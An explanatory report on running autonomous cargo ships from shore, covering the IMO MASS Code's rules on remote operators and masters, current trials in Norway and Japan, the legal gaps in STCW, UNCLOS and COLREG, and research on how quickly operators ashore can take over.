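# Remote Operation of Autonomous Ships: What People Ashore Can and Cannot Do in Emergencies, Pollution Incidents and Traffic Communication

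## What does it mean to run a ship from shore?

The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. It is the first code for such ships from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes safety rules for shipping. The definition covers both a cargo ship with nobody aboard and one with officers on the bridge and software doing the steering. To meet it, a ship must use technology that is autonomous or remotely operated and that supports or replaces work the crew would otherwise do; more automation alone is not enough.

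People ashore run a ship from a remote operations centre (ROC), a place away from the ship where they can operate some or all of its functions. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager et al., 2025) describes their job as monitoring ships and, in some situations, controlling them. The qualified people who do this job are called remote operators. Every ship has a master, the one person responsible for it at a given time. Under the MASS Code, the master may be in the ROC if nobody is on board.

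The Code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026, but applying it is voluntary for governments. IMO (2026) expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, in force from January 2032. IMO says there are still few fully crewless or remotely operated ships, though trials are increasing. Much of the interest in them comes from a shortage of seafarers. *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, an article from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, cites a 2021 industry estimate that the shortage would reach about 89,000 officers by 2026. SINTEF's researchers want one crew ashore to look after several ships.

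### One voyage

This example follows an imagined voyage by an uncrewed container ship between the Norwegian ports of Herøya and Brevik, a run of about seven nautical miles according to gCaptain. The container ship that sails there today, *Yara Birkeland*, still has people on board, so the example is based on the MASS Code and the practice of existing centres.

Running a ship from shore begins with a voyage plan. The plan can be drawn up by a navigator ashore or by the ship's autonomous navigation system, which navigates the ship without human intervention under specified conditions. The master has to approve the plan before the system uses it, and any later change to it. The system confirms to the master that it has received the plan correctly and can carry it out. The remote operator would also compare the weather, the traffic, the state of the machinery and the data link with the limits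 the authorities approved for the ship. Then a person on the quay or a machine releases the mooring lines.

While the ship is under way, the navigation system combines readings from radar, cameras and the position signals that other ships broadcast to map the surroundings and predict how they will change. If another ship is on a converging course, the system assesses the risk of collision and alters course or speed under COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. It must manoeuvre in good time and without creating a new danger for others. Otherwise, the system keeps the ship within a permitted margin of the planned track and alerts the master if circumstances call for deviating from the plan.

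At seven knots the crossing takes an hour, and the remote operator spends most of it watching. Massterly, a joint venture of the technology group Kongsberg and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, already runs a centre for this kind of work in Horten, on the Oslofjord. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes the centre's screens as showing the alarms, camera feeds and general arrangement drawings (plans of the ship's decks and compartments) that a crew has on board. Kongsberg and SINTEF are developing a simpler display for shore crews that supervise several ships at once. It shows only the most critical information in normal running and switches to the full picture when a ship runs into trouble.

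The ship therefore sends data ashore, such as its position, engine readings, alarms and video. The ROC sends back the voyage plan, changes to it and, if an operator takes over, commands to the rudder and engine. Under the Code, whether the link is adequate depends on its bandwidth, data integrity, reliability, resilience and latency (delay). The link has to be better for some tasks than others. For example, a two-second delay hardly matters when an operator is reading an engine temperature, but it matters a great deal when they are steering towards a quay.

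Several people outside the ship and the ROC also take part in the voyage. The Norwegian Coastal Administration runs a vessel traffic service (VTS) at Brevik, a government-established shore service that monitors ships in a defined area, informs them and responds to unsafe situations. The ship may be required to use a pilot, who on a conventional ship comes aboard to guide it through difficult local waters. Tugs may help the ship to its berth, and a tug's crew normally expects someone on deck to take the towline. If something goes wrong, the coastguard also becomes involved. All of them are used to calling the bridge by radio and hearing an officer answer, but on this voyage the officer is in the ROC.

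### Who decides, and when that changes

The Code divides the control of any function into acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying the decision out. A human or a computer can do each step. The usual terms for running a ship from a distance differ mainly in who makes the decision.

Under remote control, the operator makes the decisions. Someone in the remote operations centre (ROC) looks at the camera picture, decides to turn to port and sends the order, and the ship's machinery carries it out. Under remote supervision, software makes and carries out the decision while the operator watches, ready to override it by taking control of the function. The operator may watch more or less closely. Neurohr and colleagues explain that a risk assessment tool commissioned by the European Maritime Safety Agency distinguishes active from passive monitoring.

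Autonomous operation means that a system determines its actions without human intervention, under the conditions for which its makers designed and verified it. The term describes only what the machine does, so a ship can be autonomous while people supervise it. The MASS Code more or less requires this supervision for autonomous cargo ships, since a human master remains responsible in every mode and needs the means to intervene.

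These modes apply to individual functions rather than to the whole ship. IMO divides navigation alone into voyage planning, situational awareness (perceiving what is happening on and around the ship, understanding it and projecting what comes next), avoiding collisions and groundings, and executing and monitoring the route. Any of these can be autonomous or remotely operated while people on board do the others. Describing a ship as "autonomous" is therefore not very informative unless the description specifies which functions are autonomous.

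The mode may also change during a voyage. gCaptain reported on a Norwegian fish farm support vessel that undocked by itself, left harbour, passed between islands while avoiding other vessels, manoeuvred at the fish farm, then returned and docked automatically. A captain and an engineer at a centre in Ålesund monitored the whole trip and occasionally took control. A crew was on board throughout for safety and regulatory reasons.

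There are practical reasons to change modes during a voyage. Software can hold a track through open water for hours without help, but a crowded harbour or delicate work alongside a structure may call for human judgement. Remote control needs a good link, so a ship cannot rely on someone ashore to steer it where coverage is poor. The Code allows the mode to differ between phases of a voyage, provided that the ship's concept of operations, the document that describes its characteristics, sets out the criteria and procedure for each change.

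### Inside and outside the limits

An autonomous ship's safety depends on how well its design matches the conditions it meets, and the Code has four terms for tracking that match. The container ship from Herøya can illustrate all four, with invented numbers.

The **operational envelope** describes what the whole ship can do and the conditions under which it can operate safely. For this ship, it might specify the fairway between Herøya and Brevik, wind of no more than 15 metres per second and data coverage along the entire route. An **operational design domain** is narrower and covers the conditions for which engineers designed one system. For example, the ship's cameras might be designed to detect small boats reliably when visibility exceeds one nautical mile.

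Now fog cuts visibility to half a mile. The cameras are outside their design domain, which the system should detect under the Code. The ship may still be inside its envelope because the radar works and a lower speed leaves more time to react. This **degraded state** is part of normal operation under the Code, so a ship can be formally in normal operation after losing much of its safety margin.

Then the radar fails as well. The ship can no longer stay within its envelope, so it has to notify the operators and enter a **fallback state**, a predefined state such as stopping or holding position. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the ship is, so designers may need to provide more than one fallback state. A ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state is in an "unsafe state" under the Code. The Code's terms are not entirely consistent, because its chapter on system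 design also applies "fallback state" to systems that continue at reduced performance, which sounds much more like a degraded state.

### What sails today

Japan's MEGURI 2040 programme has put software in charge of navigation on ships that carry paying customers and their goods. The Nippon Foundation started the programme in 2020, and its first-stage trials in early 2022 included a voyage of about 750 kilometres from Hokkaido to Ibaraki. The second stage focuses on commercial service. The programme's purpose-built ship, *Genbu*, is a 134-metre coastal container ship that can carry 700 standard containers and runs between Kobe and Tokyo with stops on the way. It began commercial autonomous service on 30 January 2026 (森脇, 2026, *自動運航船「げんぶ」、世界初の商用運航開始…自動運転レベル4相当で一般貨物輸送*). The passenger ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* had started the month before, though the MASS Code would not apply to it because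 the code covers only cargo ships. The other two ships in the group of four are *Hokuren Maru 2*, which carries wheeled cargo, and the container ship *Mikage*, whose approval on 25 March completed the group.

Two centres support these ships by satellite, a fixed one in Nishinomiya and another in a trailer that can move along the coast. On 27 March the Nishinomiya centre supported *Genbu* and the ferry at the same time. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*, a Nippon.com article, describes this as unique in the world. Whether it was depends on what counts as support, because the centre in Horten had approval from October 2025 for one operator to look after two vessels, though only for part of a crew's work.

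The four Japanese ships apparently still carry crews. The Japanese original, *自動運航で世界をリード！ 4隻が実用化*, says that under set conditions nobody needs to operate the ship. It adds that fully uncrewed ships would still require new legislation, which implies that people remain aboard all four. The English article says the ships sail "without any human pilots under certain conditions", which is easily misread as meaning that nobody is on board. The approval corresponds to Level 4 on the scale for self-driving cars, which grades how much of the driving the system does, regardless of how many people are in the vehicle.

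*Yara Birkeland*, the best-known ship in the field, shows how slowly crews are reduced. It is an electric container ship that carries cargo from a plant of its owner, the fertiliser company Yara. Kongsberg, which supplied the technology, described an original plan in which a two-year test period would end with certification as an autonomous ship. Commercial sailings with a crew began in 2022. According to Kongsberg, the crew fell from five at launch to three by about 2024, with a further cut to two expected. By then, Yara reported, the ship could leave the quay, cross to Brevik and dock by itself while a navigator on board watched. Kongsberg wrote of robot arms that moor the ship autonomously, but Yara wrote that people still moored it by hand and that the robotic system was being tested. Yara's account is less flattering and probably more reliable.

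Since then, the main change has been moving the chief engineer's work ashore. Massterly won approval to do this for one ship in July 2025 and for two in October. In February 2026 it began a trial with three ships: *Yara Birkeland* and two electric vessels of the grocery group ASKO, *Marit* and *Therese*. Bridge teams stayed on all three. "Good tools help, but it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work," the technician on the first shift told Workboat365. This reliance on the crew limits what the trial can show about ships without one. By mid-2026 SINTEF reported that three ships were operating with one chief engineer, who sits in the ROC. *Marit* had two people aboard while awaiting final approval. The companies hope to move the navigator ashore next, and then the captain.

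The vessels that sail with nobody on board are small and carry no freight. *Reach Remote 1*, 24 metres long, maps and inspects the seabed. In 2025 the Norwegian Maritime Authority allowed it to sail without an escort vessel, after what Kongsberg describes as extensive reporting and risk assessments. *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* (Fenstad, 2026) reports that two such vessels now work in the North Sea and in Australian waters. The company, Reach, had to convince the authorities that its control was at least as good as with a crewed vessel.

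On Europe's rivers and canals, the most widely used automation keeps the captain in the wheelhouse. One supplier's track pilot, which steers along a set line, runs on about 200 inland vessels under the captain's constant supervision, according to MarineLink's *Shipping Technology Launches ST Sailing Pro, Introducing Automatic Propulsion Control*. In a Rotterdam test, the 135-metre container vessel *Letitia* undocked, crossed the port among ordinary traffic and docked again by itself. The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping* reports that with this technology, the skipper remains responsible and can step in at any moment. Neither case involves steering from shore. Neurohr and colleagues say ROCs are coming into use for remote control on inland waterways, among other places, but automation with a skipper on board is weak evidence for how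 well remote control works.

Of the jobs that remain on the Norwegian ships, the companies are moving the chief engineer's ashore before the navigator's and the captain's. A remark by a manager at Kongsberg suggests this is because the chief engineer's job already involved a lot of monitoring of automated systems. When a pump fails, someone still has to repair it on board, so the centre in Horten sends engineers out to the ship. This is feasible on a seven-mile crossing but much less so in the middle of an ocean.

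Seafarers worry about what will happen without a crew aboard. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology collected written answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships, and Tu.no's *12 grunner til at sjøfolk har lav tillit til selvkjørende skip* reproduces some of them. Respondents asked who will do all the maintenance, who will evacuate the passengers and what happens in a total blackout. Their answers can't show how an uncrewed ship would actually fare, but they come from people who do the work.

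Under the MASS Code, remote operators should not receive any task that they cannot carry out safely and effectively from the ROC, and each ship's flag state may decide that certain tasks must stay on board. These rules are general and leave open which of a crew's tasks can move ashore in practice.

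## What do the rules require of the person in charge ashore?

The remote operator may go an hour without touching the controls while the navigation system steers the container ship from Herøya to Brevik, but still has duties under IMO's MASS Code. Most of them are in paragraph 8.7, on human oversight and control, which says that people who manage the ship, aboard or ashore, should be able to interpret information from its systems, supervise those systems, verify their decisions "as appropriate" and override them "if required". The two qualifiers leave much to the discretion of whoever writes the procedures, so one company might have its operators approve every change of course while another has them check only changes that trigger an alert.

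Paragraph 10.7 covers the software that operators need for this. If the system turns the ship 20 degrees to starboard for a crossing ferry, for example, the software should give the operator timely and unambiguous information about the situation, show whether the manoeuvre is working and provide a way to adjust or stop it. It should also confirm the operator's commands where necessary.

Under the chapter on alerts, one situation should produce one alert where practicable, and the alert should explain the consequences well enough for the operator to choose a response. An alarm about a dangerous target should appear at the station that handles collision avoidance, and someone has to acknowledge it there. The master should receive alerts at all times. When an emergency alarm goes off, designated operators and the master should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over.

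### Ample time and immediate control

The operator should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness and assume responsibility (paragraph 8.7.4). The operator should also "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions without risk to the outcome of the task (paragraph 8.7.2). The override should be simple to operate, independent of the system it overrides and able to give control immediately (paragraph 16.5).

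These provisions conflict much less if they apply to different things. Paragraph 16.5 concerns the switch, 8.7.2 the operator's readiness, and 8.7.4 the warning and information the operator gets. If fog thickens over twenty minutes, for example, the ship should raise an alert when a critical system is about to leave its operational design domain. The operator can then study the radar picture before taking over, and the override still works at once.

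A sudden event is harder. Say the ship is making seven knots when a motorboat doing 13 knots comes out from behind an island half a nautical mile ahead, heading straight for it. The two close at 20 knots and meet in 90 seconds. The override can hand over the rudder in the first second, but the operator, who may have been looking at engine data, still has to find the boat on a screen, judge its course and guess what its driver will do. IMO gave no figure for "ample". Paragraph 10.7 sets a standard for takeover, a time frame that minimises risk and disruption, but gives no figure either.

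The burden also falls unevenly, because the operator has to be ready even if the designers and the shipping company have not provided the ample time they are required to provide. After a collision, it could be easier to fault the operator than a design that left them 90 seconds. One safeguard is the Code's provision that the ship's systems should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. Investigators could use this data to establish how much time the operator had.

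Staying ready for hours while nothing happens is demanding in itself. The Code contains little about this beyond a line that watchkeeping duties should maintain "operational attentiveness", and it gives no method for doing so.

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which works from the draft text, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction between the duty of human oversight and the definition of "autonomous" as working without human intervention, and doubts whether a completely autonomous function can exist under the Code. The two are probably compatible in logic, because the definition describes only what the machine does. The doubt has more force in practice, because if someone must always be prepared to take over, that person can do little else even while the ship runs autonomously. This matters to companies that want one crew to look after several ships.

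### One master at a time

Under the Code, a ship has one responsible master at a time, but that person can change during a voyage. The same master usually commands a conventional ship for weeks, whereas command ashore could change with every shift. Whoever takes over should first have enough time to establish situational awareness and become fully familiar with the ship and the ROC. Only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, displays on the ship and in the ROC should show which one, and the ship should stay under control throughout any transfer between them.

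The master and the operator at the controls may be different people. A working group discussed whether the Code needed separate provisions on which of a master's tasks others could perform. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026), the committee, which adopts IMO's safety codes, agreed that the Code did not need them "at this stage". So the division of work depends on the company's safety management system and on the ship's minimum safe manning document, which specifies whether each post is aboard or ashore.

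The master should be physically on board whenever there are "crew or persons on board". The Norwegian plan is to move the navigator ashore next and then the captain. If Norway applied this provision to those ships, the captain could not move ashore while anyone else was still on board.

The provision on the master uses the broad word "persons" and does not exempt pilots, visiting maintenance staff or people in distress, whom IMO classes as third parties elsewhere in the Code. Read literally, it would require the master to be aboard as soon as a pilot boarded or the ship picked up survivors from a lifeboat. Yet under the chapter on search and rescue, a ship should be able to accommodate survivors and give them a way to communicate with a ROC, which makes most sense if nobody else is aboard. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended a master to board a ship in mid-ocean, so this looks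 like a gap for the mandatory version to close.

### Does the centre count as part of the bridge?

Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those under STCW, the 1978 convention on standards of training, certification and watchkeeping for seafarers. They must also train in remote operation, demonstrate that they have learned it, and get to know each ship the company assigns them to. If a ship has both a crew and a ROC, the two should practise handling emergencies and system failures together.

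An operator is a qualified ship's officer who works ashore, and at first remote operations centres (ROCs) will recruit from the same scarce supply of officers as ships do. When operators renew their certificates, the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) may count experience in a ROC as equivalent to time at sea. This makes the shore job viable as a long-term career, but it also means that an operator could hold a valid certificate after years without going to sea.

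STCW is poorly suited to remote operators because it covers seafarers serving on board. Its watchkeeping rules require the officer in charge of the navigational watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a "directly associated location" such as the chartroom. Paragraph 14.1.3 of the MASS Code uses that phrase to allow a flag state to treat a ROC as a location directly associated with the bridge, or as part of the machinery space, so that the watchkeeping rules may also apply to remote operators.

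IMO reports that one delegation objected to the new text before the committee adopted the Code. The delegation argued that the text should not change mandatory requirements such as those for bridge watchkeeping, and that nobody had enough experience of how ROCs perform to decide whether one could count as such a location. The working group considered the matter and kept the text.

The practical case for that decision is that, without some reading of this kind, a ship with nobody aboard cannot comply with the rule on bridge watches. The reading also brings operators under familiar standards instead of leaving them with none. But an operator 300 kilometres away cannot get to the bridge window in a few seconds, as an officer in the chartroom can. Paragraph 14.1.3 lets a flag state assume that a remote watch is good enough, whereas the delegation first wanted to find out whether it is. Because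 a voluntary code cannot amend a treaty, another country could also take a different view of the same ship when it calls at one of that country's ports.

The committee agreed to develop the training rules in three steps: high-level provisions in the voluntary Code, then guidance while countries gain experience with the Code, and later mandatory standards in a suitable IMO instrument. Only the first step is complete. The Code calls for additional training in remote operations, but there is no international syllabus yet, so each flag state has to judge what training is enough.

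### How far the Code binds anyone

The Code's provisions use "should" throughout, even those on who commands the ship. A flag state can make them binding through its own law. No country has to offer certificates under the Code, but a company that wants one has to satisfy the flag state's authorities.

The Code applies to cargo ships covered by chapter I of SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, and only where the flag state considers other rules impracticable or insufficient. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the minimum size as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. Chapter I also generally covers only international voyages. A ship that shuttles between Herøya and Brevik never leaves Norway, so it would come under the Code only if Norway chose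 to apply it. The same goes for Japan's coastal ships. Most ships now sailing with software in charge of navigation are therefore outside the Code's formal scope.

The mandatory Code is supposed to follow an "experience-building phase", in which countries report how the voluntary Code works in practice. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* schedules the drafting for 2028, along with a new SOLAS chapter to make the Code binding. The plan is to adopt the Code in 2030 and bring it into force in 2032. In May 2026 several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious. It kept 2030 as the target for adoption but accepted that this might need to be reconsidered. One view in the committee's debate was that the date should not take precedence over the quality of the rules.

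The sceptics have the stronger case so far. The working group ran out of time in May to discuss a framework for the experience-building phase, and it did not manage to prepare its requests to the specialist sub-committees. Both tasks passed to the committee's next session, MSC 112, in December 2026, which has not yet taken place. The provisional instructions for that session are to develop the framework, a reporting template, specifications for a data repository and the requests to the sub-committees. The U.S. Coast Guard expects IMO to finalise the framework there. Even if it does, a very small number of ships will have about one year to report before drafting is due to begin in 2028.

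### Binding rules in Britain and the EU

The United Kingdom has binding rules for smaller vessels. The third edition of its Workboat Code, in force since December 2023, covers commercial craft under 24 metres and has an annex for remotely operated unmanned vessels. British regulations give the code legal force. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's marine guidance note MGN 703 is part of the same regime, but it is advice and does not itself create obligations.

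The British approach starts with small, uncrewed craft operated remotely, whereas IMO started with large cargo ships and every possible mix of crew, operators and software. The narrower British scope avoids some of the MASS Code's hardest questions, such as where the master should be when some people remain on the ship. It is also a less useful model for a ship like *Yara Birkeland*, whose crew shrinks by one or two people at a time.

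The European Union's AI Act mostly doesn't apply directly to marine equipment. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but the Act exempts AI systems covered by the EU's Marine Equipment Directive from nearly all of its requirements, including this one. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it sets technical specifications and testing standards under the directive. Human oversight requirements may therefore reach ships' equipment, but only through later and more technical rules.

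Software in a ROC is less clearly covered. The directive applies to equipment placed on board ships, so it appears to exclude a system that stays ashore. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of road traffic but has no equivalent entry for shipping. The oversight requirements could therefore not apply to an AI system that helps an operator in Horten decide when to intervene, unless it counts as high-risk for some other reason.

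### When the operator sits in another country

Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), a flag state must exercise effective jurisdiction and control over its ships, including jurisdiction over each ship's master, officers and crew. It must also ensure that a properly qualified master and officers are in charge. These duties are manageable when those people are on the ship. But if a ship is registered in Panama and its master works at a desk in Norway, Panama must still control how the master does the job, although its officials cannot enter the office to inspect it or question the staff without Norway's consent.

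IMO requires a remote operations centre (ROC) to have a separate certificate for each ship it operates. The ship's flag state, or an organisation that the flag state recognises, issues the certificate, and surveyors have to inspect the centre. The centre also needs a manning document for each ship. If it operates several ships, every flag state that has issued one of these documents has to approve the centre's overall watch plan. The flag state can also ask for the recorded data.

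These powers let a flag state decide whether a centre may run its ship, but they are much weaker once something has gone wrong and the flag state needs a person to answer questions or stop work. The Code also allows a separate management company to run the ROC, which puts another firm, possibly in a third country, between the shipowner and the operator. The Code calls for the companies to document who does what, but it cannot give one country's authorities the power to enforce that document in another.

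Criminal liability is even less clear. After a collision on the high seas, UNCLOS allows only the flag state and the accused person's own country to bring criminal proceedings against the master or anyone else "in the service of the ship". If a Polish operator in Norway caused a collision involving the Panamanian ship, Norway could be the only country able to arrest the operator immediately but have no right to prosecute. Norway might argue that the operator committed the offence on Norwegian soil, or was not in the ship's service in the sense of the convention. The states that negotiated UNCLOS in the 1970s and early 1980s had no reason to settle the point.

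In May one coastal state insisted that the Code be consistent with UNCLOS on the responsibilities of the flag state and the master. It also raised the possibility of strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for highly autonomous ships and reiterated its right to regulate their entry into its waters. Friedman argues that even unintended information gathering could put an autonomous ship's right of innocent passage through territorial waters in question. Foreign ships lose this right if they collect information to the detriment of the coastal state's security, and an autonomous ship has to record its surroundings to navigate. A coastal state would have to stretch UNCLOS to treat ordinary navigation data this way, since ships already carry radar and cameras. It would have a stronger case if a ship sent continuous video to a centre in a rival country.

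### Keeping a lookout from a desk

COLREG, unlike the MASS Code, is mandatory, and it has no exception for ships without a crew. IMO did not change COLREG's text, but made compliance with it a requirement of the Code. IMO also specified that a MASS has no privilege over conventional ships, so the container ship from Herøya has to give way whenever a crewed ship in its position would have to.

Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing" and by all available means appropriate to the circumstances. The duty rests on the vessel, and the rule doesn't specify where the person looking out has to be. This supports allowing a remote operator with good cameras and microphones, who may see better at night than an officer at a window. But the rule was written with human eyes and ears on the ship in mind. A camera feed can freeze or miss a sector, and the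 microphones may pick up mostly wind. The lookout must allow a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision, so a flag state that approves a remote lookout needs evidence that the operator can make this appraisal, not just a list of the ship's sensors.

Good seamanship is harder to automate. Under Rule 2, following the other rules does not excuse an owner, master or crew who neglect a precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen would require. The rule also recognises that a vessel may have to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. A mate who sees a yacht wandering about ahead may slow down before any rule requires it, because the yacht's skipper seems not to have noticed the ship. Software can follow the steering rules exactly and still fail to do this. Rule 2 names the master, so moving the master ashore doesn't remove the responsibility. It is less clear whether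 a remote operator who is not the master counts as "crew", because the Code defines onboard crew and remote operators separately.

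## How quickly can an operator ashore understand a situation and take over?

Estimates of how long a person needs to take control of a ship range from about 20 seconds to several minutes. The shortest comes from an experiment with simplified scenarios on inland vessels, and the longest from ships' masters who recalled how long they had needed to reach the bridge and work out what was happening. There is much less evidence on operators in a ROC dealing with a real cargo ship in trouble, so any figure for that case involves some extrapolation.

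Takeover time is measured either from an alert or from the moment when someone needs to act, until a human has effective control. The two starting points coincide if the navigation system detects a danger and raises an alarm at once. They can be far apart if the system misses the danger, because someone then needs to act before anyone in the ROC has been alerted.

### From the alarm to the turn

Suppose the container ship from Herøya is halfway to Brevik when two ferries and a yacht converge on it. Its navigation system cannot find a manoeuvre that complies with COLREG, so it raises an alert. The operator has to notice the alert, find the ship on the screens, understand the situation, decide what to do and give the command, and the ship then has to respond.

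An operator may not notice an alert. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020), a risk analysis by the classification society DNV GL for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), warns that operators can miss important events when there are too many alarms and can tire of responding to them. The operator may also be busy with something more urgent or have left the room. After the cargo ship *Solong* hit an anchored tanker off Yorkshire in March 2025, British accident investigators remarked that people can be reluctant to use functions that would warn them of trouble, according to IMarEST (2025), a professional body for marine engineers. A ROC could make such warnings compulsory, but this would add to the number of alarms.

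Finding the ship takes almost no time if the operator is responsible for only one. With several, the operator has to see which ship raised the alert, bring up its cameras and chart, and check that the joystick is connected to that ship and not to the one they were steering before.

Building situational awareness is probably the operator's slowest step when the traffic is complicated. An officer on the bridge would have seen the ferries leave their berths and the yacht tack twice, but the remote operator joins partway through. Øie and colleagues compare this with a junior officer calling the captain to the bridge, except that the captain can ask the officer what has happened. The operator has only what is on the screens, plus a recording if the designers have provided one and there is time to play it. The reason for the alert matters too, because an operator who recognises a familiar weakness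 of the software can start working on the traffic, whereas one who faces an unfamiliar fault has to understand both the fault and the traffic at once.

How long the decision takes depends on what the software offers. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes four cases. In the first, the system detects the danger and proposes a manoeuvre, which it carries out if the operator approves. In the other three, the operator has to steer manually, because they reject the proposal, because the system detects the danger but has nothing to propose, or because only the operator detects it. Approving a proposal is quick partly because the operator can do it without checking. To check it, they have to understand both the traffic and the plan, which may take nearly as long as making their own plan.

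The command itself should take very little time, since the MASS Code calls for an override that works immediately. Delay on the data link and any mismatch between the controls ashore and the settings on the ship add to that time. *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing* (Schipper and Hijdra, 2025), a study by the Dutch research institute MARIN, describes how one supplier avoids such a mismatch on an inland vessel by having the engines idle and the rudder at zero degrees at the moment of a planned handover. That works on a quiet stretch of river, but in the middle of an avoiding manoeuvre the ship is already turning when the operator takes over.

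### What does not reach the operator

Officers on a bridge learn a good deal without looking at an instrument. They feel the ship heel in a turn or the deck vibrate differently, and they hear the engine labour. They may smell an overheating cable before a detector reacts, and they can see a large part of the horizon with a glance through the windows. These cues reach them unprompted, so they often start working out what is happening before any alarm sounds.

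Physical cues from the ship reach the ROC only if a sensor picks them up and a display or loudspeaker reproduces them. In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, Lynch (2025) expects this to make decisions harder, because operators without physical cues depend more on the technical systems. Øie and colleagues describe a diminished "ship sense", a weaker or distorted impression of the ship's stability, speed and heading and of the conditions around it.

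Operators ashore can still struggle to understand a situation when they have a ship's bridge instruments in front of them. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* describes a test of a remote supervision prototype built on a complete ship bridge system. Six people used it to monitor and control simulated uncrewed cargo ships, while researchers recorded their performance and how aware of the situation they felt. The participants ran into perceptual limits even though the system was made of components that its builders assumed to be reliable. A test with six people is enough to show that these limits exist, but not to measure how much they delay a takeover.

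Camera-first displays are meant to restore some of what an operator loses by not being on the bridge. The operator sits in front of a large view from the ship's cameras, with other information arranged around it, rather than a chart with a few small video windows beside it. A group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) has developed a workstation of this kind called Prometheus. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes seven rounds of design, with prototypes ranging from a single screen in a van to an immersive cockpit. The designers revised the workstation using operator feedback, usability tests and biometric measurements. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), who used it for their own experiments, report in *Foundation models on the bridge* that it also shows clearly which mode the vessel is in and who has control.

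It makes sense to put video first because, when the navigation system fails to recognise something, the operator can help only if they have information that a person can interpret and the software cannot. People are good at interpreting images. On video, an operator may see at once that the people on a drifting boat are waving for help, while a radar echo shows only where the boat is.

Still, a screen gives a poorer sense of distance than a window does, and a distant kayak may occupy only a few pixels. Microphones can bring back some sound, but an operator at a fixed desk can't feel the ship heel. Fog, snow or salt on the lens can also take away the operator's best source of information just when the software is having trouble interpreting the same images.

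### What researchers have measured

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), from NTNU, reports the most informative experiment on this question. In it, 32 people supervised simulated vessels and had to step in when something went wrong. Each participant did this twice. In the first case, a handover, the automation detected a critical event and passed control to the participant. In the second, a takeover, the participant had to detect the event and take control without being prompted.

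The researchers varied five conditions. The participants were gamers or navigators. They monitored passively for 5 or 30 minutes before the event, supervised one vessel or three, had 20 or 60 seconds to act, and worked with or without a decision support system.

Participants performed worse when they had three vessels rather than one, when they had the shorter time window, and when they had no decision support. The longer monitoring period affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance, though half an hour is short compared with a working watch. Gamers and navigators both had useful skills, and neither group did better overall.

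That last result is easy to overinterpret, because a short intervention in a simulator mostly rewards quick orientation and steering, which gamers practise a great deal. It gives navigators little chance to use what they know about, say, how a fishing vessel behaves with its nets out. *Digital technologies can modify the decision making process on ship bridges* describes a similar result from a bridge simulator. Experienced masters and inexperienced people had to get through a narrow coastal area in fog with the help of software that plans a path around other ships, and the inexperienced people could also follow a safe escape route. This suggests that good software can make up for inexperience as long as the software is right, but taking over when it is wrong requires a different skill.

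The NTNU experiment was also small. It tested five conditions with two settings each, which makes 32 combinations, and had 32 participants, so comparing the two settings of a condition means comparing about 16 people with 16 others. Groups of that size are enough to detect a large effect but poorly suited to detecting subtler ones, such as whether three vessels and a 20-second window together are worse than the two effects added up. Everyone also did the handover first, so they knew by the second event that things could go wrong. The results therefore probably overstate people's ability to notice a danger that the automation has missed.

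The researchers set the 20 and 60 seconds as the time available, so these are not measured takeover times either. They found that people do worse with less time. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Shyshova and colleagues that did measure takeover times, on highly automated inland vessels. It suggests that operators will probably need more than 20 seconds to take over even in simplified scenarios. Harder scenarios should take longer, so 20 seconds is better read as a minimum than as a typical value.

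### What ships' masters remember

Wróbel, Formela and colleagues reasoned in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025) that an ordinary crewed ship is more or less autonomous from the point of view of a master resting in a cabin. The ship runs without the master until the officer on watch calls. The master then has to get to the bridge, find out what is wrong and take control, often without knowing how urgent the problem is.

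The researchers surveyed 47 masters online about such calls. On average, the masters estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. Some gave much longer estimates, up to 10 minutes for emergencies and 30 for routine calls. Experience made practically no difference to the estimates.

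Many of the masters also described two calls, their most recent emergency and the most stressful one of their career. On average, they took 3.2 minutes and had 10.3 available in the most recent, and took 3.1 minutes and had 8.1 available in the most stressful. The average margin was therefore at least five minutes, but some calls may still have come too late. Collision avoidance was the most common type of stressful call, even though masters deal with it throughout their careers. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that officers may have called them too late.

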